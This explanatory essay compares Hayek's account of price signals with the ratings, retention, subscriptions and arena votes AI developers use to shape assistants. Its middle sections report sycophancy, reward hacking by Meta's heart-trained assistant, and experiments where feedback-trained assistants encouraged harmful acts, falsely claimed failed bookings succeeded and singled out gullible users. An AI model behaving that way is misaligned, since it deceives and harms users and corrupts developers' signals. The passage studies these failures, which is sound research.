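# What user ratings, retention and subscriptions tell AI developers about how an assistant should behave

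## What a price tells a producer, and what an AI developer sees instead

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Besides being right or wrong, an assistant may be blunt or soothing, and it may correct a user's mistake or let it pass. The companies that develop assistants decide how these programs behave for hundreds of millions of people they never meet. They go by users' ratings, which of two responses users pick, how often users come back, whether they subscribe or cancel, and how they vote in public rankings.

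A maker of ordinary goods also serves strangers, but has prices as a guide. Whether ratings, return visits and subscriptions can guide an assistant's behaviour in the same way depends on what prices accomplish, which was the subject of a well-known argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. The question also matters in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people, although users had rated it well in tests.

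### Hayek's tin

Hayek made his argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), as part of a long dispute over whether a planned economy could allocate resources rationally without market prices. He argued that planners would lack the knowledge to do so. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which restates his argument, stresses that this objection is stronger than the complaint that planning is inefficient in practice, because no single mind ever has all the knowledge that a rational allocation requires.

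Hayek had everyday knowledge in mind, such as a shipper's knowledge of a half-empty steamer or an estate agent's knowledge of an opportunity that will be gone next week. A board of experts could perhaps collect the general findings of science, but nobody can send these everyday facts to a central authority as statistics. A statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must make the decision.

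That person, however, sees only a small corner of the economy and has to fit his plans to those of strangers. Hayek used tin to illustrate how little he needs to know about them. Suppose a new use for tin turns up somewhere in the world, or a source of supply fails. The few who know about it compete for the remaining tin, and its price rises. A manufacturer on another continent sees the higher price and uses less, perhaps by switching to a substitute. Demand for the substitute then rises, so its users also economise and look for substitutes. The adjustment spreads to everything made of tin, and hardly anyone who adjusts knows the cause. They don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell, since they should use less tin in either case.

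A price signal is information about what others want and what is scarce, which a price carries to people who need not know the reasons behind it. Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications, and the producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He was impressed that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order from anyone. He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he conceded that the system works less well as prices become more rigid.

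In the tin example, people already know that they want tin. Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, translated into English by Marcellus Snow in 2002, takes up the harder case of wants that nobody has yet identified. Hayek complained that economic theory starts from a given stock of goods, whereas people learn through competition which things are goods and how much others value them. Firms make offers, buyers accept or refuse, and the results show everyone where it is worth searching next. As in a sporting contest, which nobody would hold if they knew the winner beforehand, the outcomes are unpredictable and disappoint many of those who take part. Hayek had already applied this idea to consumers in *The Meaning of Competition*, a 1946 lecture republished by the Foundation for Economic Education in 2016. He argued that producers cannot know at the start what consumers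 want or what prices they will pay, and must find out through competition. Witt's (2013) *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* says that competition is supposed both to use the knowledge scattered through society and to create new knowledge through innovation.

Hayek accepted that if competition is worth having only where nobody knows the answer in advance, nobody can measure afterwards how much of the answer it found. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not.

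### What gives a price this power

Hayek did not list the conditions under which prices work this way, but the tin example depends on at least three features of an ordinary purchase. The first is that the buyer gives something up. A manufacturer who spends money on tin cannot spend it on wages or zinc, so he has a reason to buy tin only where it is worth more to him than what he forgoes. He could say he wanted more tin without giving anything up.

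The buyer also compares alternatives at the margin, which means that he asks what one more kilogram is worth to him and leaves aside the worth of tin as a whole. Economists describe this with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that a person would give up for one more unit of another. Take a can maker who would give up 5 kg of zinc for another kilogram of tin, and a toy maker who would give up only 2 kg. If the toy maker lets the can maker have a kilogram of tin for 3 kg of zinc, both gain. Such trades continue until the two rates meet, and where each metal has a single price they meet at the ratio of the prices:

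marginal rate of substitution of zinc for tin = price of tin ÷ price of zinc

The ratio summarizes how much a little more tin is worth to every user, measured by what each would have to give up. Hayek argued that even a planner who knew everything would need such numbers. They depend on the conditions of supply as well as on demand, which is why Hayek objected when the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that consumers, in valuing goods, thereby also value the means of producing them.

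Finally, the buyer pays for an identifiable thing. Buyer and seller agree on what tin of a stated purity is, so a rise in its price gives the mine owner a definite reason to produce more of it. If merchants sold tin only in mixed crates with copper, rope and lamp oil, the mine owner couldn't tell from a high crate price whether buyers wanted more tin.

### Why no assistant behaviour has a price

Something like Hayek's discovery of unknown wants does happen with AI assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. But no price changed as a result, because users pay the same for a conversation about a divorce as for one about a spreadsheet.

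Roughly eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, based on figures OpenAI gave at a briefing on 2 December 2026. It put weekly users at more than 1.2 billion and paying users, consumer and business together, at more than 100 million, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Advertisers may pay instead. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced tests of advertising in the free tier and in Go, a cheap plan, while the more expensive plans were to stay ad-free. But advertisers pay to reach users and have no particular reason to pay for frank answers.

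A subscriber to ChatGPT Plus pays $20 a month. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* says the fee covers more messages, a wider choice of models, voice conversations, image generation, file analysis and research tools. The subscriber cannot choose to pay more for an assistant that points out mistakes, or less for one that does not. The more expensive plans don't offer that choice either. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, which differ in how much a person may use the service and, at the top, in its speed. Within a plan's limits, another question adds nothing to the bill, so the subscriber never has to decide whether one more answer is worth paying for.

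This makes even large changes in subscriptions hard to interpret. The Information reported that OpenAI forecast subscribers to its $8 Go plan would multiply about 36 times within a year, to 112 million, while Plus subscribers would fall by 80%, to about 9 million. OpenAI expected the fall because a cheaper plan had become available, but someone who saw only the Plus figure might conclude that users were very dissatisfied with the assistant.

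Other products are sold as bundles too. A newspaper reader pays one price for the whole paper, so the editor cannot tell from sales alone which column people valued. Developers of AI assistants have the same problem and need other evidence.

### What developers watch instead

The main substitutes for a price are these.

| Signal | What people do | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, if they wish | A positive or negative verdict on that response |
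| Side-by-side choice | Pick between two responses to the same prompt | Which of the two this user preferred |
| Arena ranking | Make many side-by-side choices on a public site | The model's place in a league table |
| Return visits | Come back, or stay away | Retention: the share of users still active a stated time after first use |
| Subscriptions and cancellations | Start, keep or end a paid plan | The number of payers, and churn: the share who leave in a given period |

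Developers often collect these signals in an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, mentions finer signals, such as whether a user continues the conversation and whether the next message sounds pleased. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for the two responses of a dissatisfied customer, a cancellation is exit (leaving) and a thumbs-down is a very limited form of voice (complaining).

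A rating is a stated preference, whereas a return visit is evidence of what economists call a revealed preference, a want inferred from behavior. There is a case for trusting behavior more. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a paper on choices under risk, observes that people cannot fully put their preferences into words and argues that information from their choices can help an AI agent act on those preferences. Netflix first based its recommendations on customers' DVD ratings, then on engagement and eventually on retention, which, according to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), it found more useful for its business objectives. This is weaker evidence about what users want than it may seem, because a company can profit from a habit that its customers would rather not have.

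These signals also differ from a price in who receives them. Everyone in a market can see the price of tin and act on it with their own local knowledge, whereas ratings go to one company, which adds them up and changes the assistant for everybody. The total counts a thumbs-up from a student the same as one from a recent widower and omits the circumstances of both. This is much like the statistics that Hayek thought a planning board would have to rely on. The likeness is limited, since every firm plans internally and Hayek thought of competition as planning by many separate people. Still, he observed in 1968 that within an organisation only the knowledge of its managers can have any effect. CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that as more people use the product "we learn faster too". How much the managers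 learn depends on what a click or a visit can convey as well as on how many there are.

### Considered wants and short-term approval

Suppose a man asks an assistant to look over his application letter for a job as a delivery driver. The advertisement requires a clean driving licence, which he has, but the letter doesn't mention it. The assistant says the letter is warm and confident and that he should send it. He is pleased, clicks thumbs-up and posts the letter.

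Short-term approval is how much he likes the response when he reads it or soon after. His considered want is what he would still want after seeing the consequences, knowing the relevant facts and having time to reflect. He would surely want to have heard about the licence. The response was sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the case calls for correction or qualification.

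People often approve of what they would want on reflection. If the letter had been complete, the same praise would have served him well and he would have clicked the same button, so the developer cannot tell from the click alone whether the praise served him. Prices share this problem to some extent, because people also buy things they regret.

### How a signal reaches the model

A developer can use a signal in two quite different ways: to train a model, or to decide whether to release one.

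OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, and trains it further on examples of good responses. It then has the model write responses to many prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI combines several, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight of each affects how the final model behaves.

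A made-up calculation shows why the weights matter. Suppose that a reply pointing out the missing licence scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for being liked, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and liking a weight of 0.2, the frank reply wins:

frank: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals become 0.60 and 0.74, and training now pushes the model towards flattery, even if nobody intends it. The users' verdicts haven't changed between the two calculations, only their weight.

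Training requires far more scores than users could supply on demand, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict human verdicts and use its predictions as the reward signal. Han and colleagues built one that estimates how likely a user is to put a heart on a response from Meta's assistant. When they gave this prediction too much weight, the assistant began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

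In a release decision, the developer uses the signal to compare a finished model with the current one. Before a launch, OpenAI tests the new model's ability and safety, has experienced staff try it, and then runs a small A/B test in which it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. In one respect, a misleading signal can do less harm here than in training, because the developer is choosing among a few candidates, whereas training repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction raises the score. But a bad release reaches all users at once.

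The two uses are easy to confuse because the same data can serve both. Han and colleagues use their heart predictor as a reward signal in training and also recommend using it to block the release of any model that would earn fewer hearts. But if a model has been trained to score well on the predictor, a high score from the same predictor before release is hardly independent evidence that the model is good. The researchers advise combining the predictor with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

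### Five questions to put to any signal

Whether a given signal carries considered wants or only short-term approval depends on how it arises. Five questions help to find out:

1. Who gives the signal?
2. What does giving it cost them?
3. Do they give it before or after the consequences?
4. Does it concern a single response, a model or a whole product?
5. Can the assistant change it by influencing the user?

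For a purchase of tin, the answers are reassuring. The signal comes from the manufacturer who will use the metal, and he spends money he could have used for something else. He pays before using this batch, but a regular customer has used the previous one and can switch suppliers if it was poor. The signal is about a particular grade of tin. The metal has no means of persuading anyone to buy it, though a salesman may try, and Hayek and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith disagreed about how much such persuasion matters.

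The job applicant's thumbs-up is a worse signal. He chose to rate, and users who never rate may want something else. Clicking took him only a moment, and he did it before any employer had read the letter. Unlike a subscription, the rating applies to one identifiable response, but that response was praise, which put him in the mood to click.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while using a system, so the system helps produce the signals its developer trains it on. The developer could not then tell from a record of satisfied users whether the assistant had served their wants or shaped them. Studying this problem requires tracking what happens to users as well as what they click. In the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), one language model played the user and rated the responses.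 When the assistant was giving advice about a harmful action, another model estimated on a five-point scale how likely the user was to go through with it.

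## Thumbs and heart ratings: how a click becomes a training signal

Users who like a response from Meta's assistant can press and hold it and choose a heart. About one message in a thousand receives one. Han and colleagues explain how Meta turned these hearts into a reward signal, in enough detail to trace a rating from the click to the resulting change in the assistant.

### Why Meta chose hearts

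Meta could also have used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as approval or disapproval, and correlated with users' long-term satisfaction. They admit that such a choice often begins with "vibes" and that they check it later.

They measured longer-term satisfaction by retention, counting users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with several factors at once, to relate retention to the ratings each user gave on the first day. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column of the table applies the results to an invented group of users, 40% of whom would otherwise return.

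| First-day rating, ten percentage points higher | Odds of returning, multiplied by | Share returning, instead of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 41.9% |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 | 41.2% |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 | 38.3% |

These differences are small for such a large change in clicking. If the percentages refer to all the responses a user received, ten percentage points more means one extra heart for every ten responses, a hundred times the average rate.

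The ratios also show only a correlation. The regression controlled for how many prompts a person sent and how many images they requested on the first day, but not for why they came. Someone who wants company may give hearts and return next week whatever the assistant's tone, while someone who wants a single fact may be satisfied and never return. Meta would have to compare retention in an A/B test to learn whether an assistant that gets more hearts also keeps more users, but the live results that Han and colleagues report are about hearts.

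### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues call their heart predictor P[Love]. Each training example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the assistant's response and a label that is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. The researchers started from a fairly small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and replaced the part that produces text with one that produces a single number.

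Training reduces a quantity called the binary cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label and p the predicted probability of a heart. Suppose the model predicts 0.2. If the user left a heart, the loss is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. If not, it is −ln(0.8), or 0.22. To lower its average loss, the model has to predict higher probabilities for the kinds of response that people put hearts on.

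This is difficult because hearts are rare. A million ordinary messages contain about 1,000 hearts, so a model that predicted 0.001 every time would have an average loss of only 0.008. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%, or 100,000 in one million examples. Collecting that many takes about 100 million ordinary messages. The resulting predictions are higher than the live rate. The baseline assistant's responses had an average score of 0.022, about 22 times the share that received hearts. But the scores can still be used to compare responses or assistants.

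When P[Love] scores two responses from conversations later than its training data, one with a heart and one without, it gives the one with the heart the higher score about 85% of the time. The researchers also had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But ten versions is a small sample, and Meta had not trained any of them directly to win hearts. The correlation might be weaker for an assistant that had learned to exploit P[Love]'s mistakes.

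P[Love] could barely distinguish factual from non-factual responses. It also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely put a heart on any refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier hardly helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

### What training for hearts changed

Meta then trained three versions of a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. For prompts from real use, the assistant wrote four responses, P[Love] scored them, and training moved the assistant towards the highest-scoring one. Meta used other prompts to train it for helpfulness and safety, with reward models based on experts' judgements. A penalty limited how far the assistant could drift from the original model.

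In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
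| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%, so it is unlikely to be chance. The interval for the moderate version is under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may leave several hearts.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has an arbitrary zero point. Under the formula developers usually use to train a reward model on pairs of responses, a gap of 0.25 means an expert would choose the higher-scoring response about 56% of the time. This loss is noticeable, but less alarming than 16% sounds.

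The heart-trained assistants became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The goodbyes came about because users often leave a heart to close a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. P[Love] learned this association and tended to score a response that wrapped up the conversation higher than one that kept it going, so training made wrapping up more common. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the assistant kept saying goodbye.

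Han and colleagues suggest limiting this reward hacking by rewarding hearts only when a response already scores high on helpfulness. This should still let the assistant say goodbye to someone who is leaving, but they did not test it.

### A thousand hearts in a million messages

At the baseline rate, a million messages yield about 1,000 hearts. A 28% gain raises that to 1,280, or about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages, yet the training changed the assistant for everyone. If the same change had made 1% of responses worse, or 10,000 in a million, the number of hearts might still have gone up.

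Other AI developers have the same difficulty. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, they left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers think the developers had no reason to interrupt their work to give a rating. In usability studies at eBay, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that requests for feedback often mentioned no benefit to the user, or promised only that the feedback would improve the model.

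People who rate responses are probably not typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, notes that these ratings may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic conversations. At Meta, heart ratings were concentrated in conversations that involved bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing. A person who asks about tax therefore has less influence on the assistant's tone than one who talks to it for company, although both use the same assistant.

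A missing rating is harder to interpret than a click. P[Love] is trained on the label 0 whether the user hated the response, liked it and closed the app, or never discovered that pressing and holding brings up a heart. Nam and colleagues looked for more evidence in what developers typed next. A language model detected some feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Hearts record only approval, so an AI developer who relies on them misses most of what people express in words. The method is rough, since the model's labels matched human judgement in only 75% of a checked sample. Even perfect labels would not show whether the code was right, because a programmer can be pleased with an answer that contains a subtle error.

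*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a way to avoid counting silence as disapproval. A model first checks whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The method scores only clear verdicts, which excludes silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort. This removes many doubtful labels but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

Meta gave clicks a smaller role in another product, its AI characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team tried to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses. The team kept only the predictors for thumbs-up and for continuing, and used them to select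 example responses for training.

Using annotators did not prevent over-optimisation. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version of the characters higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in the live test, users of the new version engaged 2.9% less. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In Meta's experiments hearts were one reward among several. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues investigated in 2024 what might happen if a developer trained an assistant on users' ratings alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* they used language models as users, since repeated trials on real people would have been costly and, in some of their scenarios, ethically doubtful. They started from a small Llama 3 model with safety training and repeated these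 steps:

1. The assistant talks to simulated users, each with a different opening message.
2. The simulated users rate its responses from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes responses like those in the first group more likely and responses like those in the second less likely.

The researchers tried this in four settings. In the first, people described a harmful temptation, such as gambling or violence, and the assistant learned to encourage it. In the second, the assistant tried to book tickets or hotel rooms with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure, and the assistant learned to claim success or talk them out of the booking. In the third, users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In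 the fourth, users asked about politics, and the assistant learned to agree strongly with their opinions, however extreme. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training.

At first, every simulated user gave high ratings to such responses. For the conversations about temptations, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they could give positive feedback to harmful responses. When 2% were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent. In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in an arbitrary detail, whether the person liked red or blue, and the assistant learned to use it to tell them apart.

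A developer could easily overlook a fault that affects one user in fifty. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training was only a partial remedy. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it more often steered people away from booking at all.

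The experiments show that ratings can produce such behaviour, but not how often this happens in real products. Williams, Carroll and colleagues call parts of the set-up unrealistic, such as the tool that always fails and the users who always have a good experience when they do something harmful. Ratings were also much more plentiful than in practice, since one conversation in eight became a positive or negative example. If 2% of Meta's users were gameable and left hearts as often as everyone else, a million messages would contain only about 20 hearts from them. The model might then take much longer to learn to single them out. But people who depend on an assistant may leave more hearts than others, since many hearts come from conversations about companionship.

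Meta's live test a year later partly checks this with real users. Training for hearts made the assistant bubbly and too ready to say goodbye, but Han and colleagues do not report that it encouraged addiction or theft. However, their assistant was also trained with a safety reward, and an average rate of safety violations could hide harm to a small minority of users. Simulations have also become messier. In *Learning through Discernment*, for instance, a simulated user may give up and leave after a few words.

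### Complaints inside the conversation

When a user asks for a label on the y-axis of a chart, the developer can learn what was wrong with the response, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such remarks in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Most users in LMSYS-Chat-1M had come to compare models, while those in WildChat got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

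This kind of feedback is common. In 109 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, counting rephrased requests and requests for clarification. In WildChat, 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn onward did. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. Heart ratings have a similar bias when users give them to almost any answer more readily than to a refusal.

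Training models by rewarding praised responses and discouraging criticised ones had mixed results, and sometimes made a model worse. The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticised responses based on the complaints. For comparison, they also had it answer the original requests from scratch. They trained small models on each set of answers.

The small model Vicuna scored 6.86 on a test of short questions after training on the rewritten answers from WildChat data, and 6.38 after training on the fresh ones. On a test of longer and more complex requests, it scored 23.4 with the rewritten answers and 28.0 with the fresh ones. Vicuna had scored 26.0 on this harder test before the training, so using the complaints made it worse at that test. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in the harder requests, and that a model trained to guess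 unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They planted errors in good answers, for example by making a command delete every account instead of only inactive ones. A small model repaired 43% of the errors without feedback and 78% with it. A larger model repaired 86% without feedback and 96% with it. With complaints from real conversations, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%.

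Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that, in real conversations where only the larger model's answer with feedback had fixed the fault, a language model acting as judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues had also used a language model as judge, which may explain some of their poor results. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves a single answer, and did not train a model on the improved answers. Their evidence is also weaker for real conversations than for planted errors, because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdict on whether an answer had fixed the fault.

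Before the test, they had to discard about half of the real complaints because these applied only to the person who made them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is right to complain, but the developer should not train the assistant to make every pasta recipe vegan. The assistant can use the complaint within that conversation, but the same complaint may mislead a developer training the assistant for everyone.

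### The five questions

The typed complaint makes a useful comparison when one puts the five questions to a heart or a thumbs rating.

| Question | Heart or thumbs rating | Typed complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it? | The few who choose to click | Many of those who keep talking, but nobody who has silently left |
| What does it cost? | A tap or two | A sentence, which may earn the user a better answer |
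| Before or after the consequences? | Usually before | Usually before, though a programmer may have run the code |
| What does it concern? | One response, though earlier ones may have earned it | One response, and often a particular fault |
| Can the assistant influence it? | Yes, for example with warmth or a false claim of success | Yes, by hiding the fault |

Neither signal shows whether the user would have preferred a different response. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen between two responses. They kept one response from each pair, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model on these labelled responses. It was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than a model trained on the full pairs. However, the labels came from people who had seen both responses, whereas a user who leaves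 a heart has usually seen only one.

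## Side-by-side choices and public arena rankings

When people rate responses out of ten, one person's 7 may be another's 5. Side-by-side choices avoid this problem, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give this as their reason for asking visitors to their public website to compare responses instead of rating them.

### From choices to a score

A single choice shows only that a user preferred one response to another. Ranking dozens of models requires combining many such choices into one score per model. A simple win rate would be misleading, because a model compared mostly with weak models would look too good.

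Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that takes the opponents into account. It gives each model a score and predicts the outcome of a comparison from the difference between two scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A computer searches for the scores that best fit all the votes by minimising cross-entropy loss. Meta minimised the same quantity when it trained its heart predictor. When developers train a reward model with this formula, each response gets its own score.

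Public rankings usually convert the scores to a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Suppose A has 1,400 points and B has 1,300. The exponent is −100 ÷ 400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64%, of comparisons. The same calculation gives the following results for other leads.

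| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula also predicts results for models that have not been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. But voters could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that cycle. Chiang and colleagues accept that the formula may be wrong and calculate margins of error that hold in large samples even if it is. These margins only show how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, and a single scale may still describe voters' preferences badly.

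### What the score leaves out

Suppose 64 of 100 voters choose A because its answer reads slightly better, while 36 choose B because A's answer contains a mistake that would cost them a month's rent. A still gets a 100-point lead, because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares, whereas in a market the 36 could offer more money.

The score also combines the votes of people who want different things. Suppose 60% of voters like a warm tone and choose model W over the blunter model B in 90% of comparisons, while the other 40% choose W in only 20%. W wins 62% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), a lead of about 85 points, but B would lead by about 240 points among the second group. A developer who sees only the overall score and trains one assistant for everybody will make it warmer, even for the people who usually prefer the blunter model.

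A vote also doesn't show why the voter preferred an answer. The winning answer may have been more accurate, friendlier, longer or better laid out, and the developer has to guess which of these qualities to encourage.

Only the differences between scores matter, so the ranking might not change if every model became more flattering at the same pace. Voters' standards may also rise over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues from votes on models that stayed the same for many months.

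### Choices inside ChatGPT

OpenAI collects side-by-side choices from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that ChatGPT showed users such comparisons millions of times a day. OpenAI turned the choices into a signal for training GPT-4o, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The figure counts comparisons shown, so users may have made far fewer choices.

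One person who worked on the model told the reporters that the developer trains a language model to have the same preferences as users, and can then "stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This second model is a reward model built from comparisons and, like any reward model, it carries a risk of reward hacking.

Others who worked on GPT-4o said that early versions trained heavily on user signals had hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet when OpenAI entered one anonymously in the public arena, it did far better than expected. These accounts come from unnamed people, but the result makes sense because visitors to the arena make the same kind of choice that OpenAI had trained the model to win. A developer that trains on its own users' choices therefore cannot treat a high arena ranking as independent evidence of a more capable model. Even so, OpenAI's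 chief executive, Sam Altman, named reaching the top of the ranking as a goal in a December 2025 memo.

### The public arena

Chiang and colleagues opened the arena in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the site and labelled only A and B. After one or more exchanges, the visitor votes for A or B, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a voter can't simply favour a famous model.

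By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most voters judged a model on its first answer. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with expert raters' verdicts, which suggests that visitors were not clicking at random. But experts who read the same two answers, like the voters, don't know what would happen to someone who followed them.

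Visitors write their own prompts, which Chiang and colleagues argue makes the prompts varied and realistic. They are more varied than the questions on a fixed exam, but someone who has come to compare models may ask a riddle or trick question that they would never ask an assistant at work.

The site later became LMArena and then, on 28 January 2026, Arena, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, Arena's co-founder and chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, a far higher rate than Meta's one heart per thousand messages, even though visitors can also chat with a single model without voting.

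Angelopoulos compares this voting to democracy because it lets people guide AI towards their values. The arena is somewhat less democratic than that suggests. Unlike citizens in an election, visitors can vote repeatedly and don't have to live with the result, since they may never use the winning model again. People who use assistants every day but have never heard of the arena also have no say in its rankings.

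Developers use the site both before and after they release a model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there before release under the codename "summit". Since September 2025, Arena has also sold detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. In a press release, LMArena (2026) said it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks. By June its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, though The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that this income depends on customers' usage and is not recurring. Investors have since valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*.

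When the researchers founded the company, Arena promised that its ranking would never be biased for or against any provider. It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since developers would have little use for a ranking nobody trusted. But it depends on income from the companies it ranks, and a dispute over how it treated them began before it sold anything.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the Leaderboard Illusion

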